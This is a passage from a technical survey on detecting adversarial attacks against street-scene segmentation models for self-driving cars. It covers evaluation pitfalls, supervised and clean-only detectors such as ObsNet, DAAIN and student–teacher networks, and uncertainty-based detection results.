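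Because of the imbalance, the network trains on few clean images and may learn them badly. In theory, the order of the scores doesn't change, so AUROC stays the same and a new threshold corrects the rest. The simplest way to correct the imbalance is to keep all four copies on disk but draw one at random each time the clean image comes up. In one version of their training, Metzen and colleagues computed new attacks for every small batch of images and altered each image with a probability of one half. This takes more computation but needs no stored copies.

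Attacks are presumably rare on the road, so an output of 0.9 from a detector trained on equal numbers of clean and attacked images doesn't mean that a frame has a 90% chance of having been attacked.

### Keeping scenes and noise patterns apart

All versions of a scene should go in the same set, either training or testing. If a developer makes the attacked copies first and then splits all the images at random, as Bouhlal and Brust may have done, versions of the same scene end up in both sets.

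Such a leak can raise or lower the score. If each scene has one attacked copy, a detector that has memorized the clean version as "clean" will tend to label the attacked version clean too, which lowers the score. If each scene has four, the detector has probably seen other attacked versions of it, so memorization makes a correct label more likely and raises the score. A large network might even memorize the clean scene well enough to detect what has changed, which it can't do on a moving car, where no clean version of the frame exists. In all these cases, the score is a poor guide to how well the detector would work on new streets.

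Splitting the data by image isn't always strict enough either, because neighbouring video frames show almost the same street. The procedure above therefore splits by town.

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker adds to every image. If the same pattern appears in both the training and test images, the detector can memorize it, and a perfect score would show only that the detector recognizes that pattern. The developer should compute several universal perturbations, from different starting points or training images, and reserve some for the test.

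### Shortcuts, and how to find them

If the clean images are the original PNG files from Cityscapes and the attacked ones are JPEGs, a detector could score close to 100% without learning anything about attacks. JPEG compression works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and can leave faint edges between them, which the detector could learn to find instead. On a car whose camera compresses every frame, it might then keep flagging clean frames as attacked.

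Resizing also leaves traces. Attack code often works on shrunken images, and enlarging the attacked copies to match the originals makes them slightly smoother.

A less obvious shortcut is for the detector to look for pixel values that no ordinary 8-bit camera produces. Attack code usually works with fractions on a 0-to-1 scale. A step of ε = 0.03 is 7.65 levels on the 0–255 scale, so it turns a pixel value of 120 into 127.65. If the detector receives its training images straight from the computer's memory, it can identify the attacked ones by these fractions alone. It can identify them just as easily by values outside the 0–255 range. For example, a bright sky pixel at 250 becomes 257.65 if the code doesn't clip it. Steps 3 and 5 of the procedure remove these differences.

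A sham attack shows whether the process of making attacked images still leaves marks other than the perturbation. The developer runs the complete attack code with ε = 0, labels the results "attacked" and trains a new detector to tell them from the originals. Each sham copy should be identical to its original, so the detector has to give both the same score and classifies exactly one of them correctly. Accuracy and AUROC should therefore both be exactly 50%. Higher values mean the process is marking the images. Metzen and colleagues included an "adversary" that leaves the image unchanged alongside the real attacks in their CIFAR10 results.

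The sham attack adds zero to each pixel value, which leaves whole numbers whole, so it can't reveal the problem with fractions. A second control raises or lowers each pixel value by ε at random and processes the resulting noisy images exactly like attacked ones. If the detector trained on real attacks flags the noisy images as often as the attacked ones, it has learned to recognise altered images in general.

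A third control is to add the perturbation computed for one image to another image. The perturbation keeps its texture, including the regular grid that segmentation networks can leave in it, but usually does much less damage to the segmentation. A detector that still flags every image is responding to the texture. This is a reason to doubt that it would detect an equally harmful attack with a different texture, though relying on texture isn't necessarily a fault in a tampering detector.

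The developer can re-save the clean test images as high-quality JPEGs, or shrink and enlarge them slightly, and count the false alarms. If the count rises sharply, a software update to the camera could also trigger false alarms.

### Naming the attack

Training images are usually labelled either clean or attacked, which puts all attacks in one class, however different their noise. Drenkow, Fendley and Burlina (2022) argue in *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis* that training on these two classes biases a detector towards the attacks in its training set, whereas real attackers can vary their strategies.

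A more detailed label names the attack. Soucy and Yasaei Sekeh (2022), in *Improving Hyperspectral Adversarial Robustness Under Multiple Attacks*, used such labels in ADE-Net. They worked with hyperspectral images, which record many narrow wavelength bands instead of three colours, and reduced each image to 30 combined bands. ADE-Net's discriminator network predicts which attack was used, then passes the image to a segmentation network trained for that attack.

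Soucy and Yasaei Sekeh began with two attacks, FGSM and Carlini–Wagner, and added PGD, iterative FGSM and finally clean data. All the attacks used ε = 0.1, which has no obvious equivalent on the 0–255 scale because of the combined bands. The discriminator's accuracy on three datasets, with all parts of the training loss weighted equally, was:

| Classes | Guessing | Indian Pines | Kennedy Space Center | Houston |
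|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM and Carlini–Wagner | 50% | 95.3% | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| The same, plus PGD | 33% | 64.0% | 98.3% | 67.1% |
| The same, plus iterative FGSM | 25% | 48.0% | 73.3% | 50.5% |
| The same, plus clean data | 20% | 50.3% | 78.6% | 55.7% |

(The guessing column assumes classes of equal size.)

Part of the decline is expected, because PGD and iterative FGSM are almost the same algorithm and their noise should look alike. Few operators would need to tell them apart. The fall from 95% to 64% on Indian Pines is harder to explain, because it happened when PGD was added to FGSM and Carlini–Wagner, which work quite differently from each other. If the discriminator had identified FGSM every time and chosen at random between Carlini–Wagner and PGD, it would have scored 67%, which is close to the results on Indian Pines and Houston. Without a table of which attacks it confused, this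 explanation remains a guess.

Only the last row bears on detection, since it is the only one with clean data. Accuracy rises slightly there, which Soucy and Yasaei Sekeh attribute to the difference between attacked and clean data. A rough calculation shows how large that difference may have been. If the five classes were equally large and the discriminator named the four attacks as well as before, it must have recognised clean data about 59% of the time on Indian Pines:

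$$5 \times 50.3\% - 4 \times 48.0\% \approx 59\%.$$

The same calculation gives about 76% for Houston and almost 100% for Kennedy Space Center. The true figures for clean data were higher if the extra class made the discriminator worse at identifying which attack was used. But the published accuracies don't rule out a result of 59%, which would mean false alarms on about four in ten clean inputs.

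Indian Pines is also a single aerial scene of farmland, so the training and test data must come from the same image. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the discriminator would work on another landscape.

The poor discriminator did little harm to the complete system. With four attacks on Indian Pines, ADE-Net labelled 82.2% of the test data correctly, compared with 81.4% for a single network. This may be because the discriminator mostly confused similar attacks, for which the wrong specialist network would often work nearly as well as the right one.

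Telling attacks apart is also hard when the attacks were developed for whole-image classifiers. *Sample Efficient Detection and Classification of Adversarial Attacks* presents SimCat, a method meant to need few training examples. It identified the correct attack out of eight 27.1% of the time, while guessing would give 12.5% if all eight were equally common. Knowing which attack was used helps an operator only if the system responds differently to different attacks, as ADE-Net does. For a simple alarm, confusing PGD with iterative FGSM doesn't matter, and a developer can add up the probabilities of all the attack classes to get a single score.

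### Marking the wrong pixels

The third kind of label ignores tampering and records where the segmentation is wrong. Besnier, Bursuc and colleagues (2021), in *Triggering Failures*, trained a second network, ObsNet, to predict this for every pixel of a street scene. For pixel $z$ the label is

$$t_z = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{y}_z \neq y_z \\ 0 & \text{if } \hat{y}_z = y_z, \end{cases}$$

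where $\hat{y}_z$ is the model's label and $y_z$ the annotator's. ObsNet has the same architecture as the frozen segmentation network and starts from a copy of its weights. It reads the image as well as activations from several layers of that network, and training minimizes the cross-entropy at each pixel.

The difficulty is that a good segmentation model makes few mistakes on its training images, so ObsNet would see few examples of the class it is supposed to find. Besnier and colleagues solved this by causing mistakes. They picked a region of random shape in each image and attacked only that region with FGSM:

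$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big) \odot \Omega,$$

where the mask Ω is 1 inside the region and 0 outside it, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The label still depends on the segmentation. A pixel that was attacked but is still correctly labelled gets a 0, and one outside the region gets a 1 if its label is wrong. Failed attacks therefore need no special rule.

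The supplement to *Triggering Failures* (2021) lists attack strengths of ε = 0.02 for one dataset and 0.001 for the other two. If these are on the usual 0-to-1 scale, the first is about 5 levels out of 255 and the second about a quarter of a level. A quarter-level change would disappear if the image were saved as an ordinary 8-bit file, so the weaker attack can exist only in the computer's memory. That would ruin a dataset for training a tampering detector, but it does less harm here because the labels come from the segmentation model's errors. Misclassified pixels remained scarce even with the attacks, and Besnier and colleagues weighted them two or three times as heavily in the loss.

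Their main aim was to find unfamiliar objects. They used three sets of street scenes:

- **CamVid OOD:** real images, with one animal pasted into each test image.
- **StreetHazards:** computer-generated streets with objects such as dinosaurs and helicopters.
- **BDD Anomaly:** real images, with motorcycles and trains kept out of the training set.

Training with local attacks raised ObsNet's pixel-level AUROC from 89.1% to 90.9% on CamVid OOD, from 89.7% to 92.7% on StreetHazards and from 81.7% to 82.8% on BDD Anomaly. ObsNet matched or beat ten other methods in AUROC on all three sets, but its lead was sometimes small. On BDD Anomaly, the runner-up, MC Dropout, reached 82.6%. MC Dropout runs the segmentation network many times with random parts switched off and measures how uncertain the combined result is. Adding ObsNet roughly doubles the computation per frame, while MC Dropout with 50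 runs took 21 times as long as ObsNet.

The shape of the attacked region affected detection. On CamVid OOD, FPR95 was 54.2% without attacks, 51.9% with attacks on the whole image, 45.5% with square patches and 44.6% with random shapes. Besnier and colleagues explain that a local attack resembles an unknown object. If so, random shapes may be best for finding animals on the road but not for finding noise that covers the whole frame.

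Training the segmentation network itself, instead of a separate detector, on the attacked images reduced its mIoU from 49.6% to 41.6% on CamVid OOD, from 44.3% to 37.8% on StreetHazards, and from 42.9% to 41.5% on BDD Anomaly.

Training the detector on mistakes caused by attacks matters more as segmentation models improve. When Besnier and colleagues replaced the older SegNet with the more accurate DeepLabV3+ on BDD Anomaly, ObsNet reached an AUROC of 83.0%. ConfidNet, an error predictor that they trained without attacks, reached 80.9%, slightly worse than using the segmentation network's own confidence (81.4%). They attributed ConfidNet's result to the small number of errors it had to learn from.

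In the supplement to *Triggering Failures*, Besnier and colleagues applied FGSM to a square patch in every CamVid test image and measured how well each method found the pixels that the segmentation network labelled wrongly. ObsNet's AUROC was 91.4%, compared with 88.5% for MC Dropout and 82.5% for the network's own confidence. But ObsNet had been trained on local FGSM attacks, which differed from the test attacks mainly in the shape of the region. The experiment didn't test PGD, universal perturbations, or attacks on the whole frame.

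For a car, a map of doubtful pixels is in some ways more useful than a single label for the whole image. If an attack removes a pedestrian from the segmentation, the pedestrian's pixels now have the wrong label, and a good observer network should mark them even though they make up a tiny part of the frame. But the training labels for such a map require slow work by annotators, whereas the attack code can label each image "clean" or "attacked" automatically.

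A developer also has to decide when the map should trigger an alarm. Even a clean street image produces some doubtful pixels, so an alarm triggered by a single one would go off constantly. The developer could count the doubtful pixels in the car's path, or look for connected patches about the size of a person, and set a threshold on clean images as before. Besides adversarial perturbations, the alarm would respond to fog, an unfamiliar animal and the model's ordinary mistakes.

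## Can it learn from clean images alone?

Developers fit a clean-only detector only to clean images, and it flags whatever departs from them. In principle it needs no list of attacks. This is useful because clean images are easy to collect, while examples of an attack that doesn't exist yet are impossible to collect. The activation check by Qaseem and colleagues and the codeword detector by Görnhardt and colleagues both work this way.

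### Drawing a line around the clean images

Suppose a developer describes each street image by two numbers, its brightness $b$ and its amount of fine detail $d$, both scaled so that clean images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose also that brighter clean images tend to show more detail, with a correlation of 0.8. The clean images then form a long diagonal ellipse on a plot of $d$ against $b$.

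A density-based method estimates how common each combination of values is. If the clean images follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in two dimensions), the density falls as the squared Mahalanobis distance grows. This is the distance from the centre, corrected for the correlation:

$$D^2 = \frac{b^2 - 1.6\,bd + d^2}{0.36}.$$

Image A, at (2, 2), is bright and detailed. Image B, at (2, −2), is bright but has almost no detail. Both are the same straight-line distance from the centre, but $D^2$ is 4.4 for A and 40 for B. Only 5% of clean images have a $D^2$ above 6.0, so a detector with its threshold there passes A and flags B.

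A one-class method looks directly for a boundary around the clean images, without estimating their density. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) says this boundary corresponds to a contour of the density, which in the example is the ellipse $D^2 = 6.0$. *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2025) lists two classic shapes for the boundary, a flat surface and a sphere. In two dimensions the sphere is a circle, and a circle around the centre can't separate B from A.

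The one-class support vector machine gets round this by first transforming the features with a function φ, so that a flat boundary in the new space can be a curved one in the old. In the form that Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) give in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, it solves

$$\min_{w,\,\xi,\,\rho}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i - \rho \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot\phi(f_i) \ge \rho - \xi_i,\;\; \xi_i \ge 0.$$

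Here $f_i$ is the features of clean image $i$, $w$ and ρ define the boundary, and $\xi_i$ measures how far image $i$ falls on the wrong side of it. The developer chooses ν, which caps the share of training images outside the boundary. With ν = 0.05 and the 2,975 Cityscapes training images, at most 148 fall outside.

Both methods depend entirely on the features. An attack that moves an image's features from (0.5, 0.4) to (0.6, 0.5) leaves them well inside the ellipse, even if it removes every pedestrian from the segmentation.

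### DAAIN

Von Baußnern, Otterbach and colleagues (2021) tested the idea directly on a segmentation model in *DAAIN*. They froze the weights of ESPNet, a small network trained on Cityscapes, and shrank the images to 256 by 512 pixels.

ESPNet computes far too many activations per image for a density model to handle, so the researchers sampled them. They enlarged the activations of every layer to the size of the image, stacked them into a block and read the values at a fixed set of points. They placed the points by blue-noise sampling, which is random but keeps a minimum distance between points, so that they cover the block evenly. A minimum distance of 64 gave 1,784 values per image. The researchers expected even a local perturbation to show up in this sparse sample, because its effects should spread through the network to activations far from the altered pixels.

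They then fitted a normalizing flow to these values. A normalizing flow is a neural network that computes an invertible function, trained to turn complicated data into numbers that follow a standard Gaussian distribution. If the flow maps the activations $x$ to $z$, the change-of-variables formula gives the density of $x$:

$$p(x) = p(z)\,\left|\det \frac{\partial z}{\partial x}\right| .$$

The factor $p(z)$ is the Gaussian density, and the determinant measures how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space around $x$. For example, suppose a one-dimensional quantity has a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 10, and the flow computes $z = (x-120)/10$. The determinant is then the derivative, 0.1. At $x = 120$, $z$ is 0 and $p(z)$ is 0.399, so the density of $x$ is 0.399 × 0.1, or about 0.04.

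DAAIN's flow consists of 4, 8 or 16 blocks. Each block splits its input into two parts, passes $x_1$ through unchanged and uses it to scale and shift $x_2$:

$$z_1 = x_1, \qquad z_2 = x_2 \odot s(z_1) + t(z_1).$$

The functions $s$ and $t$ are neural networks. Because $z_1$ is still available afterwards, $s$ and $t$ can be computed again and the step undone, and the determinant is simply the product of the scaling factors. Further layers mix the values between blocks, so that each one gets transformed in turn. Training minimizes the negative log-density of the clean training images,

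$$-\log p(x) = -\log p(z) - \log\left|\det \frac{\partial z}{\partial x}\right| .$$

The obvious next step is to flag images with a low $p(x)$. This failed: the trained flow did not give lower densities to foggy or attacked images than to clean ones. Von Baußnern and colleagues therefore kept the flow only as a way of producing $z$ and scored $z$ itself. One of their scores is the mean square

$$\tau(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i^2 ,$$

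with an alarm when τ(z) reaches a threshold θ. Another fits a histogram to each of the $n$ values and adds up $\log(1/\mathrm{hist}_i(z_i))$, so that rare values raise the score. The choice mattered a great deal. Averaged over all the alterations in the study, the best AUROC was 72.3% with histograms, 67.3% with the mean square and 56.7% with a Mahalanobis distance.

The test set contained four ordinary alterations and four attacks. GD-UAP, one of the attacks, is a universal perturbation computed on a different network. The second column gives the success rate per pixel, the study's measure of how strongly each alteration affected the segmentation:

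| Alteration | Success per pixel | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 84.8% | 100.0% | 0.1% |
| Vertical flip | 88.2% | 100.0% | 0.1% |
| Frost | 30.1% | 85.0% | 59.1% |
| Colour changes | 13.5% | 66.7% | 86.0% |
| One-step FGSM, target road | 75.2% | 84.8% | 51.0% |
| Iterated FGSM, target background | 72.8% | 57.4% | 87.0% |
| GD-UAP | 35.9% | 56.8% | 87.8% |
| Iterated FGSM, target person | 31.3% | 51.7% | 92.7% |

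DAAIN separated fog and upside-down streets from clean images almost perfectly, but did little better than chance on both iterated FGSM attacks. Catching 95% of the images attacked with "person" as the target would mean false alarms on 92.7% of clean images. The weakness of the attacks can't explain all of this, because iterated FGSM with the background as its target did nearly as much damage as fog by the study's measure, and DAAIN's AUROC on it was only 57.4%.

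One-step FGSM was easier to detect than the iterated attacks, but it also used a larger perturbation: ε = 0.02 rather than 0.01, or about 5 rather than 2.5 out of 255 if those values are on the usual 0-to-1 scale. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether the number of steps or the perturbation size made it easier to detect.

Even these results overstate how well the detector would work in practice, because the table reports the best of many configurations separately for each alteration and metric. An operator has to pick one configuration before knowing which alteration will occur. The single configuration with the best average reached an AUROC of 75.3% and an FPR95 of 58.0%, and its threshold was still set separately for each alteration. Choosing a configuration by its results on known attacks also gives up part of the advantage of training on clean images. Von Baußnern and colleagues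 write that the high false-positive rate might rule out direct real-world use.

DAAIN beat both of its baselines in AUROC on all eight alterations, but the baselines were weak. One scored each image by the segmentation model's highest confidence at any pixel, and almost every street image contains some patch of road that the model labels with near certainty.

### Why fog is easier to detect than an attack

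Fog lowers the contrast of most of the frame, and a vertical flip puts the sky where the road should be. Either change is likely to disturb activations throughout the network. But an attacker only has to change the activations that determine the labels, and can leave the rest nearly unchanged.

A rough calculation shows how well this can hide an attack. Suppose the flow works perfectly, so that the 1,784 values for a clean image are independent and standard Gaussian. Across clean images, their mean square then averages 1, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/1784}$, or 0.033. If an attack shifts five values by two standard deviations, the mean square rises by an average of 5 × 4 / 1784 = 0.011. That is a third of its standard deviation on clean images, so using the mean square to detect the attack gives an AUROC of about 59%.

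A detector trained on examples of this attack could learn to add up just those five values. Their sum would differ between clean and attacked images by about 4.5 standard deviations, giving an AUROC of 99.9%. The attack leaves the same trace whichever detector is used, but in the clean-only score, the random variation of the other 1,779 values hides it. This fits Metzen and colleagues' explanation that their trained detector succeeded because it only had to learn the few directions that attacks take.

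The density itself fails for another reason. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained flows and two other kinds of density model on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles. The models assigned higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to images like those they were trained on.

When there are many dimensions, an input can have a high density and still be abnormal. In the example with 1,784 Gaussian values, the density is highest where every value is zero. No clean image comes near that point, because 1,784 random values practically never all fall close to zero. The density there is about $e^{892}$ times that of a typical clean image, so an alarm for low density would not go off for an input there.

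A follow-up by Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposes flagging inputs whose density is unusually high or low compared with clean data. This test detected the unfamiliar images in several of the difficult cases. It would catch the all-zero point, but not an attacked image whose density stays in the usual range.

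Better density models wouldn't remove the difficulty either. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that density depends on how the data are expressed. For example, some brightness values on the 0–255 scale may be common and others rare. If a developer replaces each value with its percentile among clean images, every value between 0 and 100 has the same density, so none looks rare, even though the images and the information about them haven't changed. Calling low-density inputs abnormal therefore assumes that the developer has expressed the data in the right way.

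The problem remains open. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that flows still do worse at this task than models built specifically to tell inputs apart. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) proposes a repair based on the number of independent directions in which the data vary around a point. A region can have a very high density but be so thin that it contains almost no probability, which would explain why a model hardly ever generates the images to which it gives its highest densities.

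### Students that imitate a teacher

A detector trained only on clean images doesn't have to estimate a probability density. *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection* (Rojas, 2025), a master's thesis at Leiden University, adapts a method that manufacturers use to find defective products. The thesis tests the method only on whole-image classifiers, not segmentation models.

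The "teacher" is the classifier under protection, a ResNet-18. Ten smaller "student" networks learn to reproduce its inner features on clean images, each working from patches between 7 and 65 pixels wide, depending on the dataset. An attack distorts the teacher's features in ways that the students never learned to copy, so their outputs should drift away from the teacher's and from one another's. With $f_T$ for the teacher's features, $f_m$ for those of student $m$ and $\bar f$ for the students' average, Rojas measures

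$$e = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10}\lVert f_m(x) - f_T(x)\rVert^2, \qquad v = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10}\lVert f_m(x) - \bar f(x)\rVert^2 .$$

The detector computes both quantities at each position in the image, rescales each by its mean and standard deviation on clean validation images, and adds them. The image's score is the average of these sums over all positions, and is close to 0 for a clean image.

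Rojas reports the area under the ROC curve only up to a false-positive rate of 20%, since nobody would operate a detector beyond that. Dividing this area by 0.2 gives the average true-positive rate over the range, which is 10% for guessing. For PGD with 20 steps and ε = 8 out of 255, the averages were:

| Dataset | Classifier accuracy under attack | Students | Mahalanobis | LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
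| MNIST (digits) | 99% | 100% | 100% | 68% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 3% | 92% | 78% | 34% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.4% | 44% | 84% | 35% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0% | 12% | 77% | 27% |

The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an image's features lie from those of each class. LID measures how the distances to an image's nearest neighbours grow. Both use a small model trained on FGSM images to combine their measurements from several layers, so unlike the students, they were trained on attacked images.

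The students did very well on house numbers but barely beat guessing on ImageNet, where the attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero. Their average on ImageNet rose to 89% only at ε = 64 out of 255, a change large enough for people to see. Rojas suggests that varied images make the teacher harder to imitate, and that larger students might close some of the gap. Limited computing power prevented a test of this and allowed only one training run on ImageNet, compared with five on each of the other datasets. Street scenes have the fine detail of ImageNet photographs but a much narrower range of subjects, so it's unclear from these results how the students would do on Cityscapes.

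The students train on clean images, but Rojas used adversarial images made with FGSM to choose which version of their weights to keep. He considers this step useful but not essential. He also tested an informed attacker, who succeeded about 20% of the time on SVHN but usually got past the detector on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### Unusual images and attacked images

Clean-only detectors are much better at noticing that a camera has left familiar conditions. Keser and colleagues took features from large pretrained vision models and fitted density models to those of the Cityscapes training images. Their best combination overall used a normalizing flow. With the threshold set to pass 95% of clean images, it flagged:

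- every image with dense artificial fog, and 64% of those with light fog;
- 96% of real images with snow, and 65% of those with rain;
- every image in a set of Indian street scenes.

Their FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images that *pass* at this threshold, so the figures above are 100% minus their FPR95. They did not test any attacks.

This monitor would be useless for detecting attacks in India because it would raise an alarm on every frame. It has some value as a warning of poor segmentation. A DeepLabV3+ model trained on Cityscapes reached an mIoU of 43.6% on the Indian images, and 49.4% on the quarter of them that the monitor rated most similar to Cityscapes. The gain is modest, so a street scene that the monitor rates as similar to Cityscapes can still be hard to segment.

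Work on whole-image classifiers shows that an input can be unusual without causing a wrong answer. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) altered images so heavily that people should no longer recognise them, while the classifier still gave its original, correct answer. A Mahalanobis detector flagged all of these images, but detectors based on the classifier's confidence flagged none.

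PGD can produce an image that looks nearly untouched but gets a confidently wrong label. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), using low confidence to detect attacks gave an AUROC of 37.0% at ε = 2/255 and 2.3% at ε = 8/255, which means the model was usually more confident on attacked images than on clean ones. A Mahalanobis score reached 88% at ε = 8/255, so whether an attacked image counts as unusual depends on what the detector measures. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested 16 out-of-distribution detectors on attacked images in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* and concluded that detectors do well on natural changes or on attacks, but rarely on both.

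An off-distribution alarm is therefore a different signal from an attack alarm, and a developer who wants both should give each its own score and threshold.

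## Does it catch attacks it was not trained on?

A detector trained on attacked images learns to detect at least the attacks in its training set. Attackers can use others, so a developer needs to know how much of its accuracy the detector keeps on attacks outside that set.

To test this, the developer trains the detector on one attack at one strength, sets the threshold τ on separate clean images, and then tests the detector on other attacks without changing τ. Keeping τ fixed matters because a camera operator, unlike an evaluator, doesn't know which attack produced an image, and so has to use one threshold for every image instead of picking the best one for each attack.

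Some unseen attacks differ more from the training attacks than others. A detector trained on FGSM at ε = 2/255 may well catch FGSM at ε = 8/255, but this is weak evidence that it will catch an attack that deletes pedestrians from the segmentation map and leaves the rest unchanged.

### Measuring the model's doubt

*Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation* (Maag and Fischer, 2023) tested detectors on segmentation models in this way, but did not use the same threshold throughout. A year later, Maag and colleagues extended the work to more attacks and newer models. Their detectors use only the segmentation model's output and flag unusual levels of uncertainty.

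Both studies use three measures of uncertainty at each pixel $z$: the entropy $E$, the variation ratio $V$ and the probability margin $M$. With $C$ for the set of classes and $\hat y_z$ for the predicted label, the 2024 study defines them as

$$E(x)_z = -\frac{1}{\log |C|}\sum_{y \in C} p(y \mid x)_z \log p(y \mid x)_z ,$$

$$V(x)_z = 1 - p(\hat y_z \mid x)_z , \qquad M(x)_z = p(\hat y_z \mid x)_z - \max_{y \neq \hat y_z} p(y \mid x)_z .$$

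Entropy takes all the classes into account and runs from 0 (certain) to 1 (all classes equally likely). The variation ratio is the probability left over for the classes that the model didn't choose, and the margin is the winner's lead over the runner-up. (The 2023 paper leaves out the division by $\log|C|$ and uses $1 - M$ as its margin, which carries the same information.)

Here are the values for three invented pixels on a pedestrian's coat, with 19 classes and the remaining probability spread evenly over the other 17:

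| Most likely classes | Entropy | Variation ratio | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian 0.90, rider 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| Pedestrian 0.50, road 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Road 0.98, pavement 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.97 |

The model misclassifies the last pixel, yet its prediction there has the lowest uncertainty by all three measures. Because they measure the model's uncertainty, they can reveal an attack only if the attack changes that uncertainty.

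The detectors then average each measure over the whole image and include the mean probability of each class, for a total of 22 features on Cityscapes. At 512 by 1024 pixels, these 22 numbers replace about 10 million probabilities. A pedestrian who covers 1% of the frame can change the mean entropy by at most 0.01.

The two studies compare five detectors:

- *Entropy* puts a threshold on the mean entropy and uses no other feature.
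- *OCSVM* is a one-class support vector machine fitted to the features of clean images.
- *Ellipse* fits a Gaussian distribution to the same clean features and flags images outside one of its contours.
- *CrossA*, short for "cross-attack", is a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the features and turns it into a probability. It trains on clean images and images from a single attack.
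- *Heatmap*, which only the 2024 study includes, is a network with two convolutional layers. It reads the entropy of every pixel instead of the averages and trains on the same kind of data as CrossA.

Maag and Fischer trained their detector on an iterative FGSM attack at ε = 2 out of 255, which pushes each pixel's prediction towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. The 2024 study used the one-step version. Both studies used a weak attack in the hope that it would prepare the detector for other subtle ones. None of the test attacks used exactly the same setting as the training attack.

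### Results by attack

Maag and Fischer got their most striking result on an attack that deletes pedestrians. CrossA reached 96.89% accuracy on DeepLabV3+ with Cityscapes images, at the best threshold for that attack. But the attack was strong, with ε = 25.5 out of 255, more than twice the strength at which Metzen and colleagues had hidden 92% of pedestrian pixels. It was also imprecise, leaving about 15% of all pixels with the wrong label, compared with 6.84% on clean images. Pedestrians rarely fill that much of a street scene, so CrossA probably detected damage to the rest of the segmentation map, and might miss a more precise deletion.

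Untargeted iterative FGSM tries to make every label wrong without choosing a replacement. On Pascal VOC, a dataset of photographs of everyday objects, it made the model mislabel 81% of pixels at ε = 16/255, yet the detectors did not do well on it. Maag and Fischer found that the resulting segmentation maps contained only a few classes in large, confident regions, with uncertainty only along the boundaries, and that average uncertainty was lower than on clean images.

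An attack that lowers entropy would mislead a detector trained on the attack towards the least likely class, which broke the segmentation map into many fragments and produced the highest uncertainty of any attack. CrossA uses logistic regression, which gives each feature a single weight, so if it was fitted to treat high entropy as a sign of an attack, low entropy counts as evidence that the image is clean. A one-class detector can in principle flag both unusually low and unusually high values. But OCSVM and Ellipse often did worse than the plain entropy threshold, perhaps because 19 of their 22 features also change with the number of cars and trees in the scene.

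Maag and Fischer also tested a patch attack, which alters a small rectangle of the image so strongly that labels far outside it change. In this test, the detector had not been trained on either the attack or the segmentation model. They trained one detector on outputs from DeepLabV3+ and tested it on DDRNet, and trained another on HRNet and tested it on BiSeNet. Detection worked better on BiSeNet, where the attack caused 36 percentage points more of the pixels to be mislabelled than on DDRNet.

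The 2024 study added PGD and two attacks designed for segmentation. DAG keeps perturbing an image until most pixels take the labels the attacker wants, and ALMA prox searches for a much smaller perturbation than FGSM or PGD uses. For DeepLabV3+, Maag and colleagues report the following pattern:

| Aim of the attack | Method | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | FGSM | Better at higher strengths |
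| Any wrong label | Iterative FGSM | Poor, although the attack does great damage |
| Least likely label | FGSM | Better than for untargeted FGSM |
| Map of another street | ALMA prox, DAG | Better than for the next row |
| Map of another street | PGD, universal perturbation | Weaker |
| One class deleted | DAG, universal perturbation | AUROC between 80% and 100% |

The two rows on the map of another street are useful to compare because the attacker has the same goal in both. ALMA prox and DAG made the model produce the false map but left its predictions very uncertain in places. PGD and the universal perturbation made the model produce large areas of the false map with confidence, which left less uncertainty for the detector to use. A more effective attack can therefore be harder to detect from uncertainty.

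### Results by segmentation model

The best detector also depended on the segmentation model. CrossA and Heatmap often performed best on DeepLabV3+. On DDRNet, the three detectors that need no attacked images beat them both, and Maag and colleagues concluded that training on the weak FGSM images had done little to help the trained detectors catch other attacks. All the detectors did better on PIDNet, where the attacks caused more damage.

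SETR and SegFormer are transformers, which relate distant parts of an image from the first layers on. They often withstood the attacks better than the other three models, but attacks on them were also harder to detect. CrossA was clearly the best detector for both.

Training on one attack clearly helped on two of the five models, but on one it was worse than using clean images alone. A developer therefore can't assume it will help and has to test it on the model in question, using attacks left out of training.

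### An average of best cases

In the 2024 study, Maag and colleagues tried 40 evenly spaced thresholds on the test images for each attack and kept the highest accuracy. Their figure of 89.36% is the average of these accuracies over the attacks and segmentation models.

A hypothetical example shows how this can make a detector look better than it is. Suppose the scores of clean images follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A weak attack shifts the mean to 1, and a strong attack shifts it to 4.

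| Threshold | Clean images flagged | Weak attacks caught | Strong attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (best for the weak attack) | 31% | 69% | 100% |
| 2.00 (best for the strong attack) | 2% | 16% | 98% |
| 1.64 (5% false alarms) | 5% | 26% | 99% |

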